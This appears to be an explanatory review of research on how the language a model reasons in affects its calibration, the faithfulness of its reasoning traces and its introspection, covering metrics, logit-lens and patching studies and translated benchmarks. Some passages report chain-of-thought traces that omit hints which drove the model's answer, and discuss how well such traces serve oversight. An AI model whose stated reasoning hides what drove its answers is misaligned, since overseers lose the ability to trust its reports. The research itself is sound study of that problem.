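# Does the language a model reasons in change its calibration and self-knowledge?

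## What is being asked, and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Researchers can use those probabilities to measure how sure the model is, and compare that with how often it is right. In related work, they study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and whether a model can report accurately on its own internal state. Most of the results come from English. Testing them in other languages takes more than translating the questions, because one exchange with a model can involve as many as four languages.

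Suppose a user asks in Swahili which vitamin prevents scurvy. The model reasons in English, then answers in Swahili. A developer then shows the model its answer and asks, in English, how likely it is to be right. The model gives 90%. This exchange has a question language (Swahili), a thinking language (English), an answer language (Swahili) and a self-assessment language (English). If 90% is too high, the model may have misread the question, reasoned badly, chosen the wrong Swahili word for a correct conclusion, or misjudged its Swahili answer because the instruction to judge it was in English.

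Models often reason in English about a question asked in Swahili. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. When the prompt told Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to think in Swahili, it wrote only about 2% of its trace in Swahili. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave competition mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and told it to think in French, Japanese, Thai or Swahili. It wrote much of its output in English or Chinese. Experimenters who tell a model which language to think in therefore still have to check which one it used.

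Studies often change several of the four languages together. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on multilingual confidence switched the whole prompt from one language to another, which changed the language of the question, answer and self-assessment at once. If calibration then worsens, it is impossible to tell which change caused it. Yeom and colleagues vary those three separately, calling the last the verifier language, but they switch off written reasoning in the one model that would have produced a long trace. Zhao and colleagues control the language of the trace but don't ask for a self-assessment, so neither study varies all four languages.

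### What researchers read out of a model

Inside a model, text passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model of 8 billion parameters. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix $W$ converts the hidden state $h$ into one score, or logit, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

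$$z = Wh, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability of the option the model picks as its confidence, without asking the model about it. A researcher can also apply $W$ to the hidden state of an earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model to judge its own answer and read the probability it gives to "True", or ask it to state its confidence as a number. These measures can give different results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the method of eliciting confidence among the factors that change the result.

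Most of this requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters so that others can run it and examine its internals. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank what an observer may get to see from closest to the computation to furthest from it: the hidden activations, the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace that the provider releases in its place, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step can lose information. For example, a provider's summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a reader would need to judge how sure the model was. The need for access explains why so much of the multilingual evidence comes from small models. Yeom and colleagues used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and they warn that larger or closed models may behave differently.

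A language's resource level is the amount of text available for a model to learn from. Developers rarely publish their training data, so studies use proxies for what a given model was trained on. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens in CulturaX, a large cleaned collection of web text. English scores 12.45 (about 2.8 trillion tokens), Swahili 7.49 (about 31 million) and Yoruba 4.63 (about 43,000). *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Resource level is also correlated with script, language family and the way a model splits words into tokens, and a study of eight languages, such as *The Reliance Hypothesis*, cannot separate the effects of these factors.

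### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists, who studied both in people first, call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity.

Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, over $N$ answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins $B_b$ of similar confidence, usually 10 or 15 of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

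$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average confidence}(B_b) - \text{accuracy}(B_b)\,\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. Some papers print ECE as a percentage and others as a decimal, so 23.1% and 0.231 are the same result. The absolute value removes the sign, so ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

The Brier score takes the squared distance between confidence and outcome for each answer, with no bins:

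$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is also better. A model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that it is right. But the score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them changed.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

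$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

A model's calibration can be very poor even when its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones well. Suppose a model gives ten answers (group A) a confidence of 0.90, and nine are right. It gives another ten (group B) a confidence of 0.80, and only one is right. Group A is perfectly calibrated and group B is off by 0.70, so ECE is the average of 0 and 0.70, or 0.35. To calculate AUROC, we pair each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 81 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one, and the other 18 are ties because both answers come from the same group. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90.

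The table keeps the same 20 answers and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence in group A | Confidence in group B | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Lowering group B's confidence to 0.10 fixes the calibration without changing the ranking. In the last row, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.50, which is exactly its overall accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example of the first row, in which a respondent gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This respondent ranks the answers perfectly but is massively overconfident about the wrong ones.

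Zhou and colleagues measured a real case close to the last row. On multiple-choice questions, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 8.2% in Yoruba and 23.8% in Swahili. The lower ECE is not good evidence of better self-knowledge in Yoruba, because accuracy there was 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and AUROC was 0.58. A model that answers at close to chance can still appear fairly well calibrated if it spreads its probability thinly across the options.

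### Traces and self-reports

A model can misjudge its confidence, and it can also describe its own reasoning wrongly. Two measurements of that description are both called "faithfulness", although they can give opposite results.

Reliance is whether the answer depends on the trace. To test this, an experimenter cuts the trace short, blanks it out or inserts a mistake, and sees whether the answer or its probability changes. Disclosure is whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer. Here the experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint in the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.

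Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran both kinds of test on the same English traces from three small models. At least 80% of the traces failed the disclosure test. When the researchers replaced those failing traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so a good number of the traces that never mentioned the hint still affected the answer. Some traces may have left out the hint only because they were brief. Over 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once about 90% of the time. Hints hidden in metadata or formatting went unmentioned however often the researchers sampled, which is harder to explain by brevity. So even if models were found to rely more on their traces in Swahili, a reader of those traces might still not learn what drove the answer.

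A model's calibration can also improve without introspection. For example, a model might learn from its training text that language models do badly in Swahili, and lower its stated confidence on every Swahili question by the same amount. This may well improve its calibration in Swahili, though nothing in its report depends on its own state while it answers. Its AUROC within Swahili would not change, because the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same.

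Definitions of introspection are meant to exclude self-reports that don't depend on the model's own state. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. A model fails the causal condition if it correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its training text contained that description. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the model must in some way recognise the state internally before putting it into words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) is stricter and says a model should judge its own state better than a second model can from the same text. In its experiment, models read sentences that they or other models wrote and guess the sampling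 temperature used, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Comparison with a second model is especially useful across languages, because any model can learn that Swahili questions are hard.

### Translated tests and unequal knowledge

Most of the experiments reuse a few sets of questions:

- MMMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from medicine to abstract algebra, that professional translators rendered from the English set MMLU into 14 other languages.
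- MGSM has 250 grade-school word problems, translated by professionals into ten languages, with a number as the answer.
- Belebele tests reading comprehension with the same passages and questions in 122 language variants.
- TriviaQA is an English collection of trivia questions with short free-text answers, which researchers translate for themselves.

Translated questions do not always keep their original meaning, which can distort comparisons between languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found an MGSM problem in which "every second glass" costs 60% of the price in English, but every additional glass does in German. A model that solves the German version correctly is marked wrong, probably with high confidence, so the translation error lowers its measured accuracy and makes it look overconfident. Scoring errors can have the same effect. A widely used script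 read the French number 2.000, which means two thousand, as 2. On the original data, GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Better number extraction raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. English also gained 2 points, so the remaining gap was 1.2 points, or three questions on a 250-question test.

MMMLU has worse problems in places. Reviewers for Yeom and colleagues audited 144 of its items across six languages and found major defects in 38, including fractions that had turned into dates. English had 2 bad items out of 24, while Chinese and Hindi had up to 10 each. In the same audit, the researchers' own TriviaQA translations had one bad item in 144. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) replaced MMMLU's Hindi, which Hindi speakers on the team thought read like archaic machine translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation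 Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined machine translations of five English benchmarks into European languages. Among items that a model had solved in English, a translation error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 11 points in accuracy. The errors hardly changed how the models ranked, so comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

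Using new machine translations to repair a benchmark introduces another bias. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on the same items translated by humans and by a language model. The models did better on the machine version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On Belebele, accuracy was 94.1% with human translations and 97.7% with machine translations, compared with 98.8% in English. Du and colleagues suspect that machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for models than human translations. Mistakes in the human versions could also explain part of the difference. Either way, machine-translated items may understate the gap between languages.

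The second problem is that models are less accurate in lower-resource languages, which would remain true even with flawless translation. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3 answered 61.2% of the questions correctly in English and 32.2% in Swahili. Some of that gap may be due more to culture than to language, since Resck and colleagues note that 28% of MMLU questions need culturally sensitive knowledge and that those about geography mostly concern North America and Europe. Whatever the cause, a model that is less accurate in Swahili can score worse on confidence measures without being any worse at assessing its own answers.

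*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that task performance can affect AUROC, even though AUROC ignores the absolute level of confidence. Servajean and Servajean explain that how well someone performs a task limits how much information is available for judging the answers afterwards, so a lower AUROC may only reflect weaker performance. They recommend meta-d', a measure from psychology. It is the level of task performance that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by actual performance gives the share of the available information that the model used. However, the method suits tasks with two possible answers, and the main multilingual benchmarks have four options or free text.

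*Shared Doubt* (2026) trains a small classifier in one language to estimate a model's confidence, then applies it in another. The closer the model's accuracy is in the two languages, the better the classifier's calibration carries over.

Du and colleagues address this problem by testing whether confidence falls as far as accuracy when the same items are given in another language. Their models return a probability for each option, and software acts on those numbers directly. In Swahili, accuracy was 7.3 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 3.9 points lower. Across 13 languages, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. Weaker knowledge alone would not produce this pattern, because if confidence had tracked accuracy, both would have fallen equally. As a result, a confidence threshold that accepted answers with 95% accuracy in English accepted answers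 with 90.6% accuracy in Swahili. AUROC also fell, from 0.889 in English to 0.867 on average, but that drop could still be the by-product that Servajean and Servajean describe.

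## Which language a model uses internally

Under a hypothesis researchers call the English pivot, a model handles other languages by passing through English, or something close to it, in its middle layers. If a model works on a Swahili question and its English translation in the same internal form, it should have much the same information about how sure to be of each answer. Any difference in calibration would then have to arise when the model converts the question into that form or converts the result into the language of the answer.

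The pivot language can differ from the thinking language, which readers can see in the trace. A model could write its whole trace in Swahili while its middle layers lean towards English at every word.

### Reading a middle layer

The first evidence for the pivot came from the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It relies on a feature of how transformers update their hidden states. Each layer adds something to the hidden state and leaves its length unchanged. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, then

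$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\bigl(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\bigr)$$

where $f_j$ is the computation in layer $j$, which can draw on the current token and every earlier one. Because a hidden state from layer 20 has the same length as one from the last layer, a researcher can apply the output matrix $W$ to it as well:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W h_n^{(j)}\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the last token of the prompt. In practice the researcher first rescales the hidden state, as the model does before its final step. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if layer $j$ were the last. Repeating this for each layer shows how the prediction develops.

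The lens returns tokens, and many tokens occur in more than one language. "An", for instance, is a common token in English, French and German. To tell which language a layer favours, an experimenter needs prompts whose correct next word is obvious and clearly belongs to a single language.

### Llama-2's detour through English

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) built such prompts for Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves its translation blank. The correct continuation is 花, "flower". In a second task the model repeats a Chinese word, and in a third it fills in the word missing from a description, such as one of something often given as a gift and found in gardens.

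For Chinese, the researchers chose 139 words that are a single token and whose English translation is also a single token. The probability of "Chinese" at a given layer is then the probability of 花, and the probability of "English" is that of "flower". Words in French, German and Russian often take several tokens, so for those languages the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word:

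$$P^{(j)}(\text{language } \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} p^{(j)}_t$$

They dropped words that begin with the same token as their English translation, since the two could not be told apart by the sum. The probabilities for the two languages need not add up to 1, because other tokens also have some probability.

In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply. The Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and rose steeply in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, showed this pattern, even though nothing in the French-to-Chinese prompt called for an English word. In the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, while French, German and Russian still came after it, possibly because of tokenization.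 The Chinese words were all single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. English seems to lead by less when the other language has its own token for a word.

It would be natural to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English, works in English and translates back. Wendler and colleagues stop short of that, because of a second measurement. They calculated how closely the hidden state lines up with the vectors that stand for tokens (the rows $w_t$ of $W$), relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another:

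$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, w_t) \text{ over tokens}}{\text{average of } \cos^2(w_s, w_t) \text{ over pairs of tokens}}$$

In the 80-layer model, the token energy $E$ stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then climbed to 30% just as Chinese replaced English. So in the "English" layers, most of the hidden state pointed in directions that hardly affect the next token. Those directions can hold other information, such as the context and the fact that the answer should be in Chinese. On this reading, the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

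An invented example with three numbers instead of 8,192 shows how a state could look English without being an English word. The first number is the strength of the concept FLOWER, and the second is a language scale from English (negative) to Chinese (positive). The third is context that no token vector uses, so it doesn't affect the lens's output, however large it is. The vector for "flower" is (1.0, −0.6, 0) and the vector for 花 is (0.7, 0.8, 0), so the English word has the stronger link to the concept. A middle-layer state of (4, 0, 5) is neutral on the language scale. Its logits are 4.0 for "flower" and 2.8 for 花, and if those were the only two tokens, the lens would give English 77%. If later layers change the state to (4, 2, 0), the logits become 2.8 and 4.4, and Chinese gets 83%. The lens shows a switch from English to Chinese, although the model in this example never translated anything.

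### Three explanations and what they predict

The Llama-2 result fits at least three accounts of the middle layers. The model may have translated the input into English by that point. The layers may instead contain concepts that all languages share but that lean towards English. Or the concepts may be independent of any language, and the English readings come from the lens. The table lists the results we would expect from other experiments under each account.

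| Account | Words the lens finds in the middle layers | Moving a concept between prompts in different languages | A model that never saw English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | English, including words like "the" and "of" | Works, and best with a state taken from English | No pivot, unless another language takes over the role |
| Shared concepts leaning towards English | English for words with clear meanings, less so after more balanced training | Works, perhaps with an advantage for English | Shared concepts without the lean |
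| Concepts independent of language | No consistent favourite under a fair method | Works equally well from any language | Shared concepts, unchanged |

There is also a fourth possibility, that each language has its own separate concepts, in which case moving them between languages should fail.

### Moving concepts between prompts

Researchers use activation patching to find out what a hidden state does, as opposed to which words it resembles. They run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If the output changes, the copied state caused the change.

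Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (*Separating Tongue from Thought*, 2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any of the first 12 layers, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Over the next few layers it answered "limone", Italian for lemon, and from about layer 16 onwards it answered "libro", Italian for book. The output language therefore reached the last token at an earlier layer than the concept, and could change without it.

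This could still happen if the model had a separate version of each concept for each language. To exclude that, the researchers averaged the hidden states for one concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. If each state is a shared concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average keeps the concept:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\bigr) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

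If the concept and language are entangled, the model should not be able to use the average. Inserting the average at the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt led Llama-2 to produce the new concept in Chinese with a higher probability than inserting a single source did. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain. Several other models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, also did better with the average.

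This result is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple nouns, but it does not exclude translation into English. If Llama-2 had translated all five words into the English "book", their average would also be "book", and the result would have been the same.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of translation in *When Meanings Meet*. They patched concepts into EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 26 points during its training. In one condition they took the concept from a prompt that copies an English word, and in another they averaged it over pairs of non-English languages. If the middle layers contained English words, the English source should have worked best. It did early in training when the output was English, but when the output was Chinese or Russian, the average without English did as well or better. The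 comparison is imperfect because averaging also removes noise and the English condition had only one source, but we would have no reason to expect this result if the model were literally translating through English.

Körner and colleagues also read the outputs by hand and found that some of the improvement from patching had little to do with better translation. The French word "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado. Without patching, EuroLLM could use the avocado meaning, but a state averaged over many languages contains only the lawyer meaning. The unpatched model copied the French word "tour", while the patched model translated it as "tower". The same effects may explain part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues saw from averaging, although these effects still require the averaging to preserve the concept.

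The newest patching experiment examines the order in which a model sets the language and content of its output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, collected sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failing one. As controls, they used a state from a different sentence and an average over all sentences, neither of which carries the original sentence's content. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, every patch, including the controls, switched the output to English at layers 15 to 16. The patch from the matching sentence began to do better than the controls at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions that the model had got wrong in one language and right in another, patching from the correct run gave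 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a patch from an unrelated question stayed near chance.

Switches to languages other than English mostly took effect later, at layers 22 to 24, and less often. At best, 44% of Khmer outputs switched to Chinese and 8% of Ukrainian outputs switched to Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for switches to English. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, but at different layers.

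Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as a default English signal. However, the prompts that supplied the patch in those cases had asked for English. The experiment therefore shows that a request for English can take hold earlier and more easily than a request for Russian, but not that every prompt passes through English. Qian and Scherrer also patched only the last token, so they could have missed signals at other positions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also supports English as a default. Its interventions on two models pushed the output towards English more easily than away from it, and removing the internal signal for Chinese or Spanish returned the output to English. A model with a default output language could still have concepts that belong to no language.

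### Whole sentences and other training mixes

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested full sentences, which give broader evidence of how a model handles language than single nouns do. Four larger models wrote sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and the study used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya-23-35B. A model that translated the whole sentence into English would need prepositions and articles too, so this pattern fits concepts shared across languages better than literal translation.

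The share of words that passed through English varied by model. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's training covered 23 languages, the broadest range of the four, and Gemma's was the most heavily English.

The same study includes an intervention. The researchers computed a steering vector for a topic, for example by subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love", and added it to the model's hidden states as it wrote:

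$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v, \qquad v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

Schut and colleagues counted an output as a success if it contained the intended word and remained coherent. Vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. If the concepts were independent of language, the source language should have made little difference. They conclude that the models make key decisions in an English-centred space. English text may also just give a cleaner estimate of the same shared direction, since the models represent English best. The vectors for a topic were fairly similar across languages, which suggests that they share much of their content.

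Changing the training mix tests more directly whether English is special. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2, Swallow (Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it on Japanese) and LLM-jp (trained half on English and half on Japanese). When working in Japanese, Llama-2 passed through English, Swallow showed a good deal of Japanese in its middle layers, and LLM-jp showed almost no English when repeating a word or filling one in. With languages that neither Japanese model had focused on, LLM-jp leaned towards Japanese when the output was Chinese and towards English when it was French, so it had no single fixed pivot language.

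Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the month when the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured answers that fit the culture of the model's dominant internal language, and later layers moved towards the correct answer. They tested only a small set of such questions, but the result suggests that a bias towards English can affect which answer a model favours as well as the word it uses.

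The evidence from Aya-23 is more mixed. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) examined the 8-billion-parameter version as it translated from English into Chinese. The lens found Japanese words in layers 20 to 27, though Japanese was neither the input nor the output language. Llama 3.1 showed mainly English until its final layers. But English was still the strongest language inside Aya too, so Trinley and colleagues count this as only partial support for the idea that balanced training replaces the pivot with several languages. English was also the input language in that example, which may explain some of its strength. Across 54 translation tasks, the output language affected the middle layers more than the input language did.

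Training also seems to affect the language in which a model starts to reason. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) examined the first token of the reasoning trace and found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than two models trained to reason in Japanese did. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) examined the later steps in which the answer forms. It reports a similar progression through the layers in all the languages it tested, with high-resource languages most like English.

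### A model that never saw English

All the models discussed so far were trained on a large amount of English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount by training small models from scratch in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Their main models have 12 layers and about 177 million parameters, and the share of English in the training text ranges from 90% to 20% across these models. Another model was trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

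To look inside the model, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce what part of each layer adds to the hidden state. It can use only a few active units, or features, at a time, so each feature tends to stand for something a person can recognise. A feature in one layer can contribute to that layer and every later one, so researchers can follow a chain of features from input to output.

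They then measured how evenly each feature $f$ responds to the five languages. With $p_\ell(f)$ as the share of the feature's activity that comes from language $\ell$, the score is the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell(f)\,\log p_\ell(f)$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

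Scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training text. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Sharing in the middle layers therefore does not require English, or any dominant language, since the four languages had equal shares. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that models generally work by translating into English. Still, as the share of English rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between English features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84%.

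These results fit shared concepts better than literal translation, with a lean towards English that grows with the amount of English in training. They come from very small models, and the shape did not appear in a four-layer version. Harrasse and colleagues also found it in Llama-3.2-1B, but that model is still much smaller than the ones most people use.

### Why the logit lens cannot settle the matter

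The lens expresses every hidden state as a distribution over tokens, so it cannot return "a concept with no language". As the invented example showed, a state that is neutral between languages will look English if English words have stronger links to the concepts. The lens also misses anything that doesn't directly affect the next token. Even when it correctly finds an English word in a middle layer, that doesn't prove that later layers use the word.

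Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) showed more clearly how much this matters in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, which applied several methods to the same hidden states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Besides the logit lens, they used a tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer so that the layer's hidden state predicts the final one. A third method, which didn't use words, recorded where the hidden states for each language tend to lie and identified which language's group a new state was closest to.

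The ordinary lens gave the most English results. In Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers, it found strong English where the third method already favoured the language of the task. The gap was smaller in the models with the most multilingual training. Both alternatives have problems too. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final, non-English output, so it may erase the intermediate English that researchers are looking for, and Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. The third method learns from text in each language, so it picks up traces of the input. Nobody has a ground truth to compare the methods with, and Bayazit and colleagues did not run interventions, so they can show that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

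A middle layer that holds shared concepts can also hold plenty of information about which language the input is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) fed the same 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French to Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. Even in layer 8 of 16, at least 98% of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. Martins and Dunn take this as a challenge to the idea of language-free middle layers. It is a good argument against the strongest version of that idea, but it doesn't conflict with the patching results, because a state made of a concept part plus a language part would produce both findings.

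The language part is harder to remove than to find. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a simple classifier could still recognise the language after researchers removed the directions they thought encoded it. The edit that seemed to improve reasoning most also made the model stop answering in the requested language. An apparent benefit of "language-free" reasoning may therefore come from the model switching to a language it handles better.

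### From shared concepts to confidence

Even a perfectly shared middle would leave room for differences in calibration, because researchers usually measure confidence at the last layer, after the model has turned its concepts back into a particular language. Suppose a model picks the right option for the same 87% of multiple-choice questions in English and Swahili, but its late layers express the choice half as strongly in Swahili. In English, the logit of the chosen option is 3 above each of the other three, and in Swahili it is 1.5 above. The confidence is then

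$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+3} \approx 0.87 \quad \text{in English}, \qquad \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+3} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{in Swahili}$$

The model gives the same answers in English and Swahili, so its accuracy is the same in both. It is perfectly calibrated in English but underconfident by 27 points in Swahili.

Something like this weakness does occur in the late layers. When Harrasse and colleagues gave their models extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German, the late layers changed most, and the features that changed most also became stronger. Zhou and colleagues measured how calibration varies from layer to layer.

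Errors in processing the input can have the opposite effect. Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers then had to recombine. EuroLLM, which had no Swahili in its training data, mostly failed to translate Swahili words. If the early layers turn a word into the wrong concept, the later layers may process it just as they would the right one and produce a wrong answer with no loss of confidence. That would fit Du and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell further than confidence outside English, though they did not look inside the models to find the cause.

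Shared concepts don't guarantee similar answers. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two proprietary models gave answers with different meanings to more than 55% of matched English and Swahili prompts. The models may have separate concepts for the two languages, or they may share concepts but express them differently because their training text differs between the languages. Telling which explanation is right would require access to the models' internals.

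To report its confidence in Swahili, a model must also connect whatever internal state reflects its uncertainty to Swahili words for doubt, which may be far rarer in its training data than the English ones. Because information about language is present in every layer, the model can detect that the conversation is in Swahili, and it may have learned to sound more or less confident in that language regardless of the question. The patching experiments moved nouns such as "book" and "mill" from one language to another, but they did not test whether a signal that the model is unsure of a fact transfers equally well.

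## Calibration of answer probabilities in over 100 languages

In 2022, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that two early multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, were poorly calibrated on classification tasks, especially in low-resource languages. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) reports an average expected calibration error of 7.3% in English and about 18% in 11 other languages for five models fine-tuned on English questions.

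*Beyond the Final Layer*, first released in October 2025, covers far more languages. Zhou and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families, using 1,000 MMMLU questions in each of 15 languages and 400 Belebele questions in each of 122 language variants. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the language of the question. The model answered with the letter of an option, and the probability of that letter served as its confidence. Of the four languages in an exchange, only that of the question really changes, because the model writes no reasoning trace, isn't asked to judge itself, and answers with the same set of letters in every language.

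### English compared with other languages

The table gives the MMMLU results. LLaMA3 is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and "other" is the average over the 14 languages besides English.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other | AUROC, English | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
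| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
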